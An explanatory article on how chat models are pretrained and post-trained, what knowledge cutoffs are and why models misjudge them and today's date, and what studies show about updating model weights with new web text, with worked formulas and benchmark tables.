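# Why language models do not know today's news, and whether corrections made after training last

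## How a chat model is trained and released

A large language model is a computer program that computes which words are likely to come next in a text. By repeating this, it can produce an answer, a summary or a piece of code. Chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that their developers have trained further to behave as assistants. Most of what a chat model can state without looking it up comes from text that its developer collected before a cutoff date. After the developer releases the model, ordinary use does not change it.

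This arrangement raises the question of how a product built on a fixed model can answer questions about this morning's news. It also underlies a dispute among researchers over what happens when developers correct errors through human feedback, further training or direct changes to the stored numbers. They disagree about whether these corrections repair an error, hide it or move it elsewhere. Both issues depend on what happens at each stage of training.

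### Tokens, weights and the next-token loss

Language models work on tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed list. A common word is usually one token, while a rare surname may take four or five. The first version of Apertus, a family of open models from Swiss research institutions, has a list of 131,072 tokens (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026, *Apertus 1.5*).

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. A mid-sized model has tens of billions of them. Given a sequence of tokens, the program uses the weights in a series of multiplications and additions to compute a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Software then picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities,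 adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model has no separate table of facts, so when it names a country's capital correctly, that is because its weights give the right token a high score in that position.

In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model predicts every token of a document from the tokens before it. The loss measures how badly it did:

L(θ) = −(1/T) · Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

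Here θ stands for all the weights, T is the number of tokens, and xₜ is the actual token at position t. The loss is zero if the model gave every actual token a probability of one, and it grows without limit as those probabilities approach zero. Training software calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it.

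In a simplified example, suppose the model is predicting the last word of the training sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra". It has only three candidates, with scores of 2 for Sydney, 1 for Canberra and 0 for Melbourne. Softmax gives Sydney 67%, Canberra 24% and Melbourne 9%, so the loss on this token is −ln 0.245, or 1.41. Suppose Canberra's score is a single weight, currently 0.5, multiplied by a signal of 2 from the earlier words. The slope of the loss with respect to that weight is (0.245 − 1) × 2 = −1.51. With a step size of 0.1, the weight rises by 0.151 to 0.651. This raises Canberra's score to 1.30 and its probability to 30%, and lowers the loss to 1.19.

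Sydney's probability has dropped to 61%, though its score has not changed. A real update changes billions of weights at once, and most of them also affect many other predictions.

### Collecting the text and pretraining on it

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, is one of the few developers that publish what they trained on. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the full process of building a model family, from raw web pages to finished assistants. The example used here is Olmo 3 Think 32B, which has 32 billion weights and writes out its reasoning before it answers.

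Its developers began with 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, running from mid-2013 to December 31, 2024. The snapshots held 252.6 billion documents. Filtering out spam, adult sites, very short pages and anything not in English left 38.7 billion, and deleting exact copies cut this to 12.8 billion. The developers then kept only the most recently crawled page from each cluster of near-copies, which left 9.8 billion. Finally, they removed repeated passages such as page headers, leaving 9.7 billion documents.

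A classifier then scored each page for quality. Within each topic, the developers discarded the bottom 40% and repeated the best pages up to seven times. The model does not learn facts that appear only on discarded pages. The developers also added scientific PDFs, computer code, math pages and Wikipedia. In the final mix, general web pages supply 76% of the tokens and the PDFs about 14%. Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks together supply 0.04%, from a March 2023 copy.

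Pretraining ran over 5.5 trillion tokens in batches of about eight million, which comes to roughly 650,000 weight updates. Two shorter stages followed with the same next-token objective. Midtraining used 100 billion tokens of better material, much of it math, code and question-and-answer text that other models had written. The developers ran this stage twice, with the data in a different order each time, and averaged the two sets of weights. The midtraining mix also included the newest text the developers describe, about 5 billion tokens from a crawl of scientific, educational and general sites that ended on June 3, 2025. A long-context stage then raised the amount of text the model can handle at once from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens.

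The result is a base model, which continues text but has not yet been trained as an assistant. It may answer a question, or it may follow it with more questions, as in a web page of exam exercises.

### Turning a base model into an assistant

Post-training is all the training after pretraining, and it turns the base model into an assistant. The usual recipe goes back to InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on these answers. Contractors then ranked several model answers to the same prompt. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model to score answers, and used the scores to train the first model further. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original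 GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The techniques were older, but this paper combined them for a general assistant. ChatGPT came out later that year.

The first step, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model further on example prompts paired with the desired answers. The loss is the same as before, but developers usually compute it only on the answer's tokens. For Olmo 3 Think, other language models generated most of the answers, chiefly Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. About 86,000 of the 2.25 million examples deal with safety. Ettinger and colleagues removed answers that mentioned other developers or cutoff dates, presumably because Olmo would have learned to repeat these as statements about itself.

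Preference training makes answers that people or graders prefer more likely. In the classic version a rater sees two answers to one prompt and picks the better. A reward model, which is typically a language model rebuilt to output a single number, learns to predict the picks. It relies on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons:

P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

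Here r(A) is the reward model's score for answer A to the prompt. If both answers have equal scores, the chance that the rater picks A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A leads by one point and 88% if A leads by two. Training adjusts the reward model until its percentages fit the raters' picks. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model toward answers with high scores. The formula uses only the picks, so a false answer that raters like will score well.

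Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the language model's weights without using a reward model. It increases the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the model's probabilities before this stage.

Olmo 3 Think went through DPO on 200,000 pairs, with no human raters at all. A large model wrote each chosen answer and a much smaller one wrote each rejected answer, on the assumption that the large model's would be better. The developers checked what the pairing added, using a smaller development version with 7 billion weights. Further fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone lowered its average score across ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. The chosen answers had become too weak to be worth imitating, but the contrast with something worse still carried useful information. (Most of these benchmarks test math, code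 and reasoning, so the result says little about factual accuracy.)

The last step is reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. For a math problem, the checker compares the final answer with the known one. For code, it runs tests. The model writes a group of G answers to each prompt, and each answer earns an advantage equal to its own reward minus the group's average:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)

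If two attempts out of eight are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each right attempt gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. The update makes the tokens of the right attempts more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely. If all eight attempts are right, or all eight are wrong, there is no signal, and the Olmo developers drop such groups. Their prompts also included general chat, which another language model graded, so "checkable" applies only loosely to that part.

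A model's factual knowledge can change during these steps. PopQA is a set of short factual questions, many about obscure people and works. Olmo 3 Think 32B scored 33.1 on it after SFT and 37.0 after DPO, then fell to 31.9 after reinforcement learning, while its math scores rose. Run-to-run noise on PopQA is around 0.2 points, so these changes are probably real, though this is only one benchmark and one model.

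The order of steps also varies between developers. Xu and colleagues put reinforcement learning before DPO in Apertus 1.5. Lin (2026) stresses in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that fine-tuning and human feedback change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. Researchers disagree about how deep those changes go.

### Safety testing and release

Before release, developers test for harmful behavior. On the safety benchmarks that Ettinger and colleagues used, Olmo 3 Think 32B averaged 64.8 after SFT, 65.3 after DPO and 68.8 after reinforcement learning. Another three weeks of reinforcement learning produced version 3.1, which scored 83.6. But a sibling model designed to answer quickly without written-out reasoning fell from 92.1 after SFT to 89.5 at the end of training. Developers also test models manually. For Apertus 1.5, Xu and colleagues list manual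 tests before release on topics including weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking, disinformation, health advice and defamation of private persons.

Ai2 announced Olmo 3 on November 20, 2025. The training runs for the 32B Think model looked like this, going by the figures in Ettinger and colleagues:

| Stage | Material | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens | about 45 days |
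| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens, run twice | about 1.5 days |
| Long-context stage | 100 billion tokens | about 1 day |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2,253,916 examples | about 2 days |
| DPO | 200,000 pairs | several days |
| Reinforcement learning | 104,869 prompts | about 5 days |

The table counts some stages in examples and others in tokens, which hides how much larger pretraining is than post-training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports 45 billion tokens of post-training for the whole Olmo 3 family and 5.93 trillion tokens in the full pretraining mix, or about 130 tokens of pretraining for each token of post-training. For SmolLM3, a small open model from the company Hugging Face, the figures are 37.5 billion and 8 trillion, a ratio of more than 200 to one.

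Nearly eleven months passed between the end of the general web crawl and the model's first public use. Even the small late crawl was five and a half months old by then, and it supplied only about 0.1% of the training text. The runs in the table took about 56 days in all, but that figure excludes the work of developing the recipe, which included cleaning the data, training many small trial models and going through five rounds of candidate mixes for midtraining alone. A developer with more staff and chips could presumably shorten the gap but could not eliminate it, because text has to exist before anyone can filter it and train on it.

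The weights are fixed at release. For a commercial chatbot, the company copies them to many servers and sends each user's message to whichever copy has room. Anyone can download the weights of an open model like Olmo and run a copy. The copies are identical, and each one reads its weights to answer a question without changing them. As Lin notes, the model does not keep learning in use once training ends.

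The context, which is the text a model is given when it answers, does change from one request to the next. It includes instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the product has found. It usually also includes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer that the software places before the user's first message. The user normally does not see this prompt. It may set the tone, describe the available tools or forbid certain topics. It often states today's date, since the weights cannot supply it.

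## What a knowledge cutoff is and why models misjudge their own

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which its training text ends. Developers usually give it as a single month, which is only an outer limit on what the model knows. A model's answers may be current almost to the cutoff on one subject and years behind on another. Models are also often wrong about their own cutoff when users ask for it.

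### Four dates

The stated cutoff is the date the developer gives for the end of the training data. Some developers also give a reliable cutoff. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a specification page for a Claude model, defines it as the date through which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". The effective cutoff is the date through which a model's answers on a given subject are current. Specification pages do not list it, because it differs between subjects and someone has to measure it. The release date is the day the public can start using the model, usually months after the training data ends.

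Anthropic gives Claude Haiku 4.5 a reliable cutoff of February 2025 and a training data cutoff of July 2025. The model launched on October 15, 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025), when its knowledge was seven and a half months old by the first date and two and a half by the second. The dates probably differ because the text came from different sources. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* dates the end of the public internet text to February 2025 but gives no date for the non-public data from third parties. Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* mentions only July. Someone who reads just that page will expect the model to know about the spring of 2025, which is after the reliable cutoff.

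In the company's newer models, the two dates are the same. Both are June 2026 for Fable 5.1, and Anthropic's *Models overview* of November 2026 shows June 2026 for all four current models. The overview links to the company's Transparency Hub for details of both cutoffs, but the hub's entries for three of those four models describe the training data without dating it, though Anthropic (2026) gives their release months. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* states a single "knowledge cutoff" for that model. A separate profile, also titled *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), indicates that the model was on the market by early September. Google's *Gemini models* also stated a single cutoff for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which Google has since shut down.

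| Model | Stated cutoff | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | July 2025 (reliable: February 2025) | October 2025 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 (reliable: the same) | September 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 30, 2026 | September 2026 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | January 2025 | November 2025 |

The time between cutoff and release ranges from about two months for Fable 5.1 to nearly ten for the Gemini model. Google gives no cutoffs in its October 2026 list of models, which includes Gemini 4 Argon.

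### Why the boundary is blurred

People keep writing about an event for years. The first reports appear within hours, while court rulings, encyclopedia articles, anniversary pieces and textbooks come later. If the event happened in the last month before the cutoff, the training text contains only the first reports. Each appearance of a fact changes the weights a little, as in the Canberra example, so a fact that appears on only a few pages may never become the most probable answer. Anthropic's *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models* describes the resulting knowledge as solid on well-covered topics and thin on anything rare, recent or niche.

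New crawls also contain old pages. A crawler copies whatever is online on the day it visits, so a snapshot from December 2024 includes pages that nobody has edited since 2015. Deduplication is meant to remove duplicates, but it compares wording, and two versions of an article can differ enough for both to remain. If the training text contains a dozen versions of a company's encyclopedia entry, and ten of them name the previous chief executive, the next-token loss favors predicting that name.

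Midtraining and fine-tuning, which come later, have the opposite effect because they add newer text. But they usually add far less text than pretraining does, as with Olmo 3's small late crawl.

Jeffrey Cheng, Marc Marone and four colleagues traced these effects in *Dated Data* (2024), the paper that introduced the idea of an effective cutoff. As Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) recounts, they collected successive versions of the same documents, fed them to a model and measured its perplexity on each. Perplexity is the next-token loss in another form:

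perplexity = e^L

A loss of 1.41 gives a perplexity of 4.1, so the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Perplexity is lowest on text that resembles what the model trained on. If it is lowest on the 2020 version of an article and rises for later versions, the model's knowledge of that subject dates from about 2020, whatever the stated cutoff. The team could check which versions of a document had gone into Ai2's OLMo because its training text was public, but they could not do this for closed models.

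van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, list the estimates from *Dated Data* for eight open models. All eight fall before the end of the training data. The gap is six months for five models with data up to September 2020, three years for OLMo-7B and Falcon-RW-7B, and four years for RedPajama-7B. When van Adrichem and colleagues applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta with data up to December 2023, they got May 2019. These figures concern Wikipedia text, where old versions are unusually plentiful, so they are probably near the bad end of the range.

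The same researchers propose another test, based on grammar. They give a base model the words "In [year] there" and measure the probabilities of the next word. The more likely words are "was" or "were" for 1960 and "is", "are" or "will" for 2040. The model's implied current year is the first year for which the present and future forms together are more probable than the past forms. Across 13 base models, this year differed from the end of the training data by 0.85 years on average, compared with 2.71 years for the perplexity estimates.

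van Adrichem and colleagues count both differences as errors. That is unfair to the perplexity method, since the gap between the newest text and the typical text on a subject is what *Dated Data* set out to find. The two results for Llama 3.1 8B are compatible: its verb tenses switch at 2022, and its Wikipedia knowledge is from around 2019.

The grammar test also shows that a late training stage can make a model's implied year more recent. Ai2 pretrained OLMo 2 on a large general web corpus and then on a smaller, better-selected one. The implied year of the one-billion-parameter version was 2021 after the first stage and 2023 after the second.

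### Several cutoffs in one model

News questions measure the boundary more directly. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and used a language model to draft some 8,400 questions from the main stories. They then hand-picked 1,713 questions, about seven per week, that nobody could have answered before the news broke, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel on December 4, 2024. The same language model graded every answer from 0 to 2 against a reference answer, and its grades agreed well with those of two human annotators on a sample of 500.

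An algorithm called PELT then looked for dates at which the average grade changed abruptly. It splits the time-ordered grades into segments so as to minimize

Σ cost(segment) + β · (number of splits)

The cost is typically the sum of squared distances from the segment's mean, and β is a penalty that discourages splitting at every small fluctuation. For example, the grades 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0 have a mean of 1 and a cost of 6 as a single segment. Splitting them in the middle reduces the cost to zero but adds β, so the algorithm splits if β is below 6. The user doesn't have to choose the number of splits in advance, so the method can find more than one boundary in a model.

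It found two in Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025 with a stated cutoff of January 2025. The average grade was 1.25 before February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. Over the same three periods, refusals rose from 29% to 47% to 95%. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have pretrained the model on text up to early 2023 and then added a limited amount of newer material.

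Their own results give some reason to doubt this. Moonshot's Kimi K2, two Mistral models and Google's Gemma 3 27B all have their first drop within a week of Claude's. Four developers are unlikely to have all stopped collecting text in the same month, so a shared cause seems more plausible, perhaps a change in the public web archives or a run of harder questions starting in February 2023. Harder questions cannot fully explain the drop, because xAI's Grok models and DeepSeek R1 show no drop at that point. The final drop is easier to interpret, since it falls within weeks of the stated cutoff for Sonnet 4 and within three months for Gemma 3 27B.

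For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the only drop came in September 2023, about ten months before the stated cutoff. Refusals complicate all these measurements because developers train assistants to decline questions about events after a declared date, so a model may refuse a question it could otherwise answer.

Outdated knowledge can also do harm when a question doesn't mention a date. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per deciliter in factory workers called for action. The model applied older, less strict American thresholds and gave no sign of uncertainty. The European Union had set its limit at 15 in February 2024, after the model's training text ended.

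Meta states a cutoff of December 2023 for Llama 3.3 70B, but the measured cutoff depends heavily on the subject. Pęzik and colleagues place it at October 2023 for news questions. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* that the model's accuracy on American economic data and share prices fell to chance after the second quarter of 2021.

### Why a model cannot report its own cutoff

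When Pęzik and colleagues asked Grok-4 for its cutoff, the answer was November 2023. xAI gives the cutoff as November 2024, and the results from the news questions support that date. GPT-OSS-120B's answer was September 2021, two years before its measured boundary.

A model's weights contain no record of when the developer stopped collecting text. The model generates a cutoff date as it does any other word, from patterns in its training text, most of which is older than the model and about other subjects. Early versions of ChatGPT had a cutoff of September 2021, and many web pages repeat that date, which is probably why GPT-OSS gave it as its own.

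The year mentioned most often in a model's training text can be much earlier than the latest year the text covers, so a model that inferred the date from these counts would guess too early. van Adrichem and colleagues searched OLMo 2's pretraining text for phrases of the form "In [year]". The most frequent year was 2008 in the first stage of pretraining and 2010 in the second, though the text runs to 2023. After the second stage, the one-billion-weight base model's answers about the current year averaged 2011 over ten phrasings, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After supervised fine-tuning, it answered 2023 for every phrasing.

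To find out what fine-tuning had added, the researchers retrained the base model on altered examples. When they deleted every example containing a number of 1000 or more, the model still answered nine of the ten phrasings with a year, and the year was always 2021. When they added 200 to every four-digit number, the model gave the current year as 2223. So fine-tuning teaches a model to answer consistently across phrasings, and the years in the examples determine which year it gives. OLMo 2's answer matched its real cutoff because 2023 was the most common year in its fine-tuning examples.

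A model that cannot date the end of its knowledge might still recognize which individual facts it knows. This matters to financial researchers, who test forecasting methods on past months, because the test is worthless if the model learned the outcomes in training. Qian and colleagues therefore assembled 2,226 dated American facts from 1999 to 2026: 1,353 values of economic series such as inflation and unemployment, 540 month-end share prices and 333 Federal Reserve rate decisions.

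The model first had to pick the correct value for each fact from three or four candidates. A separate prompt listed every candidate twice, once with "I know this value" and once as a guess with "I do not know this value", so each choice combined an answer with a claim about whether the model knew it. For 47% of the numerical facts, a model could be right just by repeating the previous month's value, so the researchers left these out of the accuracy score. "Unchanged" was the correct rate decision in 78% of months, so they gave rises, cuts and unchanged rates equal weight. With these controls, guessing gives an accuracy of about 27%.

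| Model | Correct | Claims to know | Correct when claiming to know | Correct when denying it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

Every model was more accurate when it claimed to know a fact, so the claims carry some information. But GPT-5's denials are almost useless for identifying what it doesn't know. On facts dated before its measured boundary, it was right about 75% of those it denied knowing. After the boundary, that fell to 33%, so luck does not explain the 75%. Asked for Intel's closing price in January 2021, GPT-5 chose "I do not know" and guessed 55.51, which was correct to the cent. The two small Qwen models made the opposite error, claiming knowledge of about 70%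 of the facts while scoring not far above chance.

Some of GPT-5's shortfall may come from the multiple-choice format. Picking 55.51 out of four prices is easier than recalling it, so "I do not know" is a fair answer from a model that can only recognize the price. The gap between accuracy and claimed knowledge was widest for share prices, where GPT-5 was right 59% of the time and claimed knowledge 5% of the time. The gap was small for rate decisions, which are much easier to remember. OpenAI has since released newer models, which may behave differently.

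A model's claims to knowledge do not reliably end where its knowledge ends, either. For GPT-5, both end in the third quarter of 2024, in line with its stated cutoff of September 2024. Llama 3.3 70B claimed knowledge up to early 2023, seven quarters past the point where its accuracy had dropped to chance. These boundaries depend on a threshold the researchers chose. With a looser threshold, the gap between them grew from one quarter to six for GPT-4o but stayed at six or seven for Llama.

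Telling a model to answer from an earlier date changes what it claims to know far more than what it answers. When GPT-5 was told to assume that today was the last day of the month before each outcome, its claims of prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that later knowledge also affected answers about 900 historical events that Llama 3.3 70B could date correctly. They told the model that its knowledge ended in the year of an event or up to nine years earlier, then asked whether the event had ever occurred. The model gave the required "no" in 72% of cases. This rose to 90% when it first wrote one sentence restating its cutoff and another recalling relevant facts with their dates.

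### When a real event looks like the future

Suppose a model's training text ends in June 2026. A user mentions the result of an October 2026 election, and the model replies that the election has not happened yet. The cutoff explains why the model lacks the result, but the model could have replied that it had no information, so the denial must come from a further mistake. The model may be treating its cutoff as today's date, which would put October in the future. Or it may be placing its cutoff too late, so that a real election should have left some trace in its training text.

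A little probability theory shows what the absence of a trace is worth:

P(real | no trace) = p·m / (p·m + 1 − p)

Here p is the initial probability that the report is true, and m is the probability that a real event of this kind would be missing from what the model learned. If p is 50% and the report describes a major event well before the cutoff, m might be 5%, and the probability that the report is true falls to 5%. For an event after the cutoff, m is 100% and the probability stays at 50%. For an event in the last months before the cutoff, which the training data covers thinly, m might be 60%, and the probability falls to 38%. A language model may not compute anything like this, but one that treats last month like 2015 will reject true reports. Llama 3.3's misplaced claims about economic data are a mistake of this type.

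Many products put the date in the system prompt to correct a model's wrong idea of today's date. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this on a small OLMo 2 model that they had fine-tuned with the year in its system prompt. They set the stated year to each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. When asked directly, the model gave the stated year 94.6% of the time. But the year at which it switched to the future tense matched the stated year only 1.7% of the time, and always fell between 2019 and 2030. A model can therefore answer that the year is 2041 and still continue "In 2035 there" with "will".

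Results for larger models were mixed. Qwen3.5-27B repeated the stated year every time and shifted its tenses to match in 53% of cases, the best result, while Gemma 3 27B did so in 26%. The researchers also edited the weights directly. An edit aimed at verb tense moved the implied year to within six years of all eight targets, but the model still gave the current year as 2022 or 2023 when asked. In OLMo 2, the year implied by tense and the year given when asked also seem to be handled differently inside the model. The link between year and tense runs through the token for the year, while the direct answer has no consistent location.

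The study measured grammar in short sentences, and it is an open question whether a model with stuck verb tenses is also more likely to deny recent events. Still, the study gives a reason to doubt that a date in the system prompt will solve the problem.

In at least one case, Anthropic has given a model more than a date. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models on June 12, 2026, three days after their release, because of US government export controls, and restored access on July 1. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a passage about these events from the system prompt of Claude Opus 5, which has a reliable cutoff of May 2026. The passage lists the events with their dates, states that they happened after the period covered by the training data, and instructs Claude to confirm them and not deny that the suspension happened.

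Anthropic evidently thought a denial was likely enough to guard against. Even a model that knew its cutoff exactly would have had reason to doubt the story, because it is improbable that a government would force a company to withdraw its newest models within days. So p starts low, and a lack of information doesn't raise it. The model needed the facts in its context, and a notice like this one supplies them for only one event.

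## Why the weights are not updated as news breaks

Developers of general chatbots do not train their models on each day's news, although doing so would seem to make notices in the system prompt unnecessary. They could use an existing technique called continued pretraining, in which a developer resumes next-token training of an existing model on newer text. They have several reasons for not doing this daily, some much better than others.

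### Forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the sharp loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. Researchers first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. It happens because most weights affect many predictions, so a change that helps one can hurt another.

Suppose a single weight, w, affects two facts. The right answer to a new question scores 2w − 1, and the right answer to an old question scores 1.5 − w. Each question also has one wrong answer, whose score stays at 0. When w is 0, softmax gives the right new answer a probability of 27% and the right old answer 82%. Training on the new fact raises w. At w = 1, the new answer rises to 73% and the old one falls to 62%, so the model gets both questions right. At w = 2, the new answer reaches 95%, but the old one falls to 38%, so the model now favors the wrong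 answer to the old question.

This is the stability-plasticity trade-off. Plasticity is a model's capacity to take in new material, and stability is its capacity to keep what it had. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey of the field, describe the ideal as a low total loss on everything so far,

L_old(θ) + L_new(θ)

when the old material is partly or wholly unavailable. A training run on today's news computes only the second term, so nothing in it resists damage to the first.

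Replay limits forgetting by mixing old text into the new. Regularization penalizes changes to weights that matter for earlier tasks, and other methods put the new learning in separate weights. Hou and colleagues cite experiments on models with 405 million and 10 billion weights in which a little replayed text and a careful learning-rate schedule kept forgetting close to negligible. They also cite experiments in which repeated fine-tuning of models with 1 to 7 billion weights reduced knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension, with larger declines in the larger models. Some of that loss may have been recoverable, since another team found that models can get worse at a task while keeping the knowledge behind it.

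The training method also matters. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training* (Ren, 2026) reports that setting fewer than 0.05% of a model's weights to zero was as effective as ordinary fine-tuning at teaching it new skills. With reinforcement learning, accuracy on earlier tasks stayed near its starting level, while with other methods it fell by up to 5.4 points. But these were skills, and it seems doubtful that deleting weights could store the names and numbers in a week's news.

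### Six models and sixteen months of web text

The most direct evidence on news comes from *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, September 2026), which updated six open base models with 1 to 8 billion weights. Five had a cutoff of December 2023, and the sixth, Google's Gemma 3 1B, had a cutoff of August 2024. The new text came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages filtered for educational value, and included only pages crawled after each model's cutoff. For most models, that meant pages from March 2024 to June 2025. The main training set held 6 billion tokens.

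They tested the models on Daily Oracle, a benchmark that Hui Dai and two colleagues introduced in 2025. Its software turns each day's news articles into true/false and four-option multiple-choice questions. The question pool covered January 2020 to June 2025, with about 25,000 questions from before 2024 and 9,700 from 2024 onward.

The main measure was Macro-F1. For each possible answer, F1 combines precision (how often the model is right when it gives that answer) with recall (how many of the questions with that answer it catches):

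F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of F1 over the possible answers, so it penalizes a model for favoring one of them. On the older true/false questions, a model that always answered "yes" would get 53% accuracy but a Macro-F1 of only 0.35.

Macro-F1 on questions from after the cutoff rose by 0.043 on average, with gains for five of the six models. The average gain on older questions was 0.027. The last two columns of the table show the percentage of all true/false questions from after the cutoff on which the answer changed.

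| Model | Original pretraining tokens | Macro-F1 change, older questions | Macro-F1 change, after cutoff | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.05 trillion | +0.06 | +0.09 | 25.3% | 13.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 2 trillion | +0.04 | +0.07 | 20.6% | 15.6% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 4.05 trillion | +0.05 | +0.05 | 21.5% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9 trillion | +0.02 | +0.04 | 18.1% | 13.2% |
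| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 trillion | 0.00 | +0.02 | 16.0% | 14.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9 trillion | −0.01 | −0.01 | 10.7% | 11.8% |

These gains are small. When the researchers retrained two of the models, scores moved by up to 0.015, about as much as the changes in the bottom two rows. They also tried two to nine learning rates per model and reported the best, which probably inflated the results a little. Even after training on sixteen months of new web text, OLMo 2 7B, which gained the most, was still a poor source of news. Its accuracy on true/false questions about events after its cutoff rose only from 54% to 63%, where guessing gives about 50%, and its accuracy on multiple choice rose from 50% to 53%.

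It isn't clear that the models learned the news at all. Öncel and colleagues wrote extra questions from pages published after the last of the training text, so no model could have read about those events. Macro-F1 still rose by 0.028 on average, about two-thirds of the main gain. The models also did not improve much more on questions drawn from pages in the training set. The researchers reasonably take both results as evidence that the gains do not come from memorizing pages, but the results also suggest that the models learned few specific facts. They may have learned background, such as who holds an office or which disputes are ongoing, and used it to guess better. The results for Llama 3.2 3B fit this explanation, since its score barely changed on questions from before 2024 and rose most on the newest ones.

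Old knowledge survived largely because much of the training text was not new. Only 30% to 40% of the web addresses in these crawls had never appeared in an earlier one. The rest were known pages, many presumably unchanged, so the training run included replay of old text without anyone adding it. Öncel and colleagues argue that a real update would work the same way, and they are right about updates from a general web crawl. But the past day's news articles would overlap much less with earlier text, so their result is weak evidence that nightly training on news would be safe.

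General ability hardly changed. The average over thirteen standard tests of reasoning, science and common sense stayed within 0.01 of the original for every model. Some individual scores fell more. OLMo 2 7B dropped from 0.64 to 0.58 on a common-sense test and from 0.92 to 0.88 on arithmetic. None of the tests measures safety.

### The exchange rate between learning and forgetting

An average can stay level while thousands of individual answers change. Öncel and colleagues therefore compared each model's answers before and after its update. Acquisition is the share of all questions that went from wrong to right, and forgetting is the share that went from right to wrong. Then

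net gain = acquisition − forgetting

On true/false questions from before the cutoff, the updates turned 8.5% to 13.1% of all answers from right to wrong, depending on the model. Most of the models still gained more correct answers than they lost.

The two rates rise together. Across 191 pairs of measurements from different models, learning rates and training sets, the best-fitting line was

forgetting = 0.60 × acquisition + 0.025

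A run that newly gets 20% of the questions right would lose 0.60 × 20% + 2.5% = 14.5% that it had right, for a net gain of 5.5 points. Substituting the line into the definition gives a net gain of 0.40 × acquisition − 0.025, which is negative when acquisition is below about 6%. An update that teaches the model very little therefore tends to make it slightly worse. A very aggressive update also tends to make it worse, because at the highest learning rates forgetting matched or exceeded acquisition, much as happened with w = 2 in the example above. Overall, 82% of the configurations had a positive net gain.

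The line is a rough guide, because the correlation is 0.68 and the line therefore accounts for a little under half of the variation. Guessing may also inflate both rates. If a model guesses on 40% of the true/false questions and guesses afresh after its update, a quarter of those guesses, or 10% of all questions, will go from wrong to right and another 10% from right to wrong, even though the model has not learned or forgotten anything.

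The fit does not give an exchange rate for frontier models. The largest model in the study had 8 billion weights, and the training was plain next-token prediction with nothing added to protect old knowledge. A frontier developer could add replay or penalties and might get a much better rate. However, models with more pretraining tokens per weight generally gained less from the update, so heavily trained models might also gain less. With only six models, that correlation could easily be chance.

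Repeated updates did little harm. The researchers split the new text into three half-year periods and updated Llama 3.2 3B on each in turn. Its score on questions from before 2024 went from 0.536 to 0.535, and its scores on later questions ended close to those from a single large update. Three rounds are far fewer than the 365 in a year of daily updates, and every round again included old pages. Forgetting is a good reason to update carefully and to mix in old text, but it doesn't rule out regular updates.

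### Compute cost

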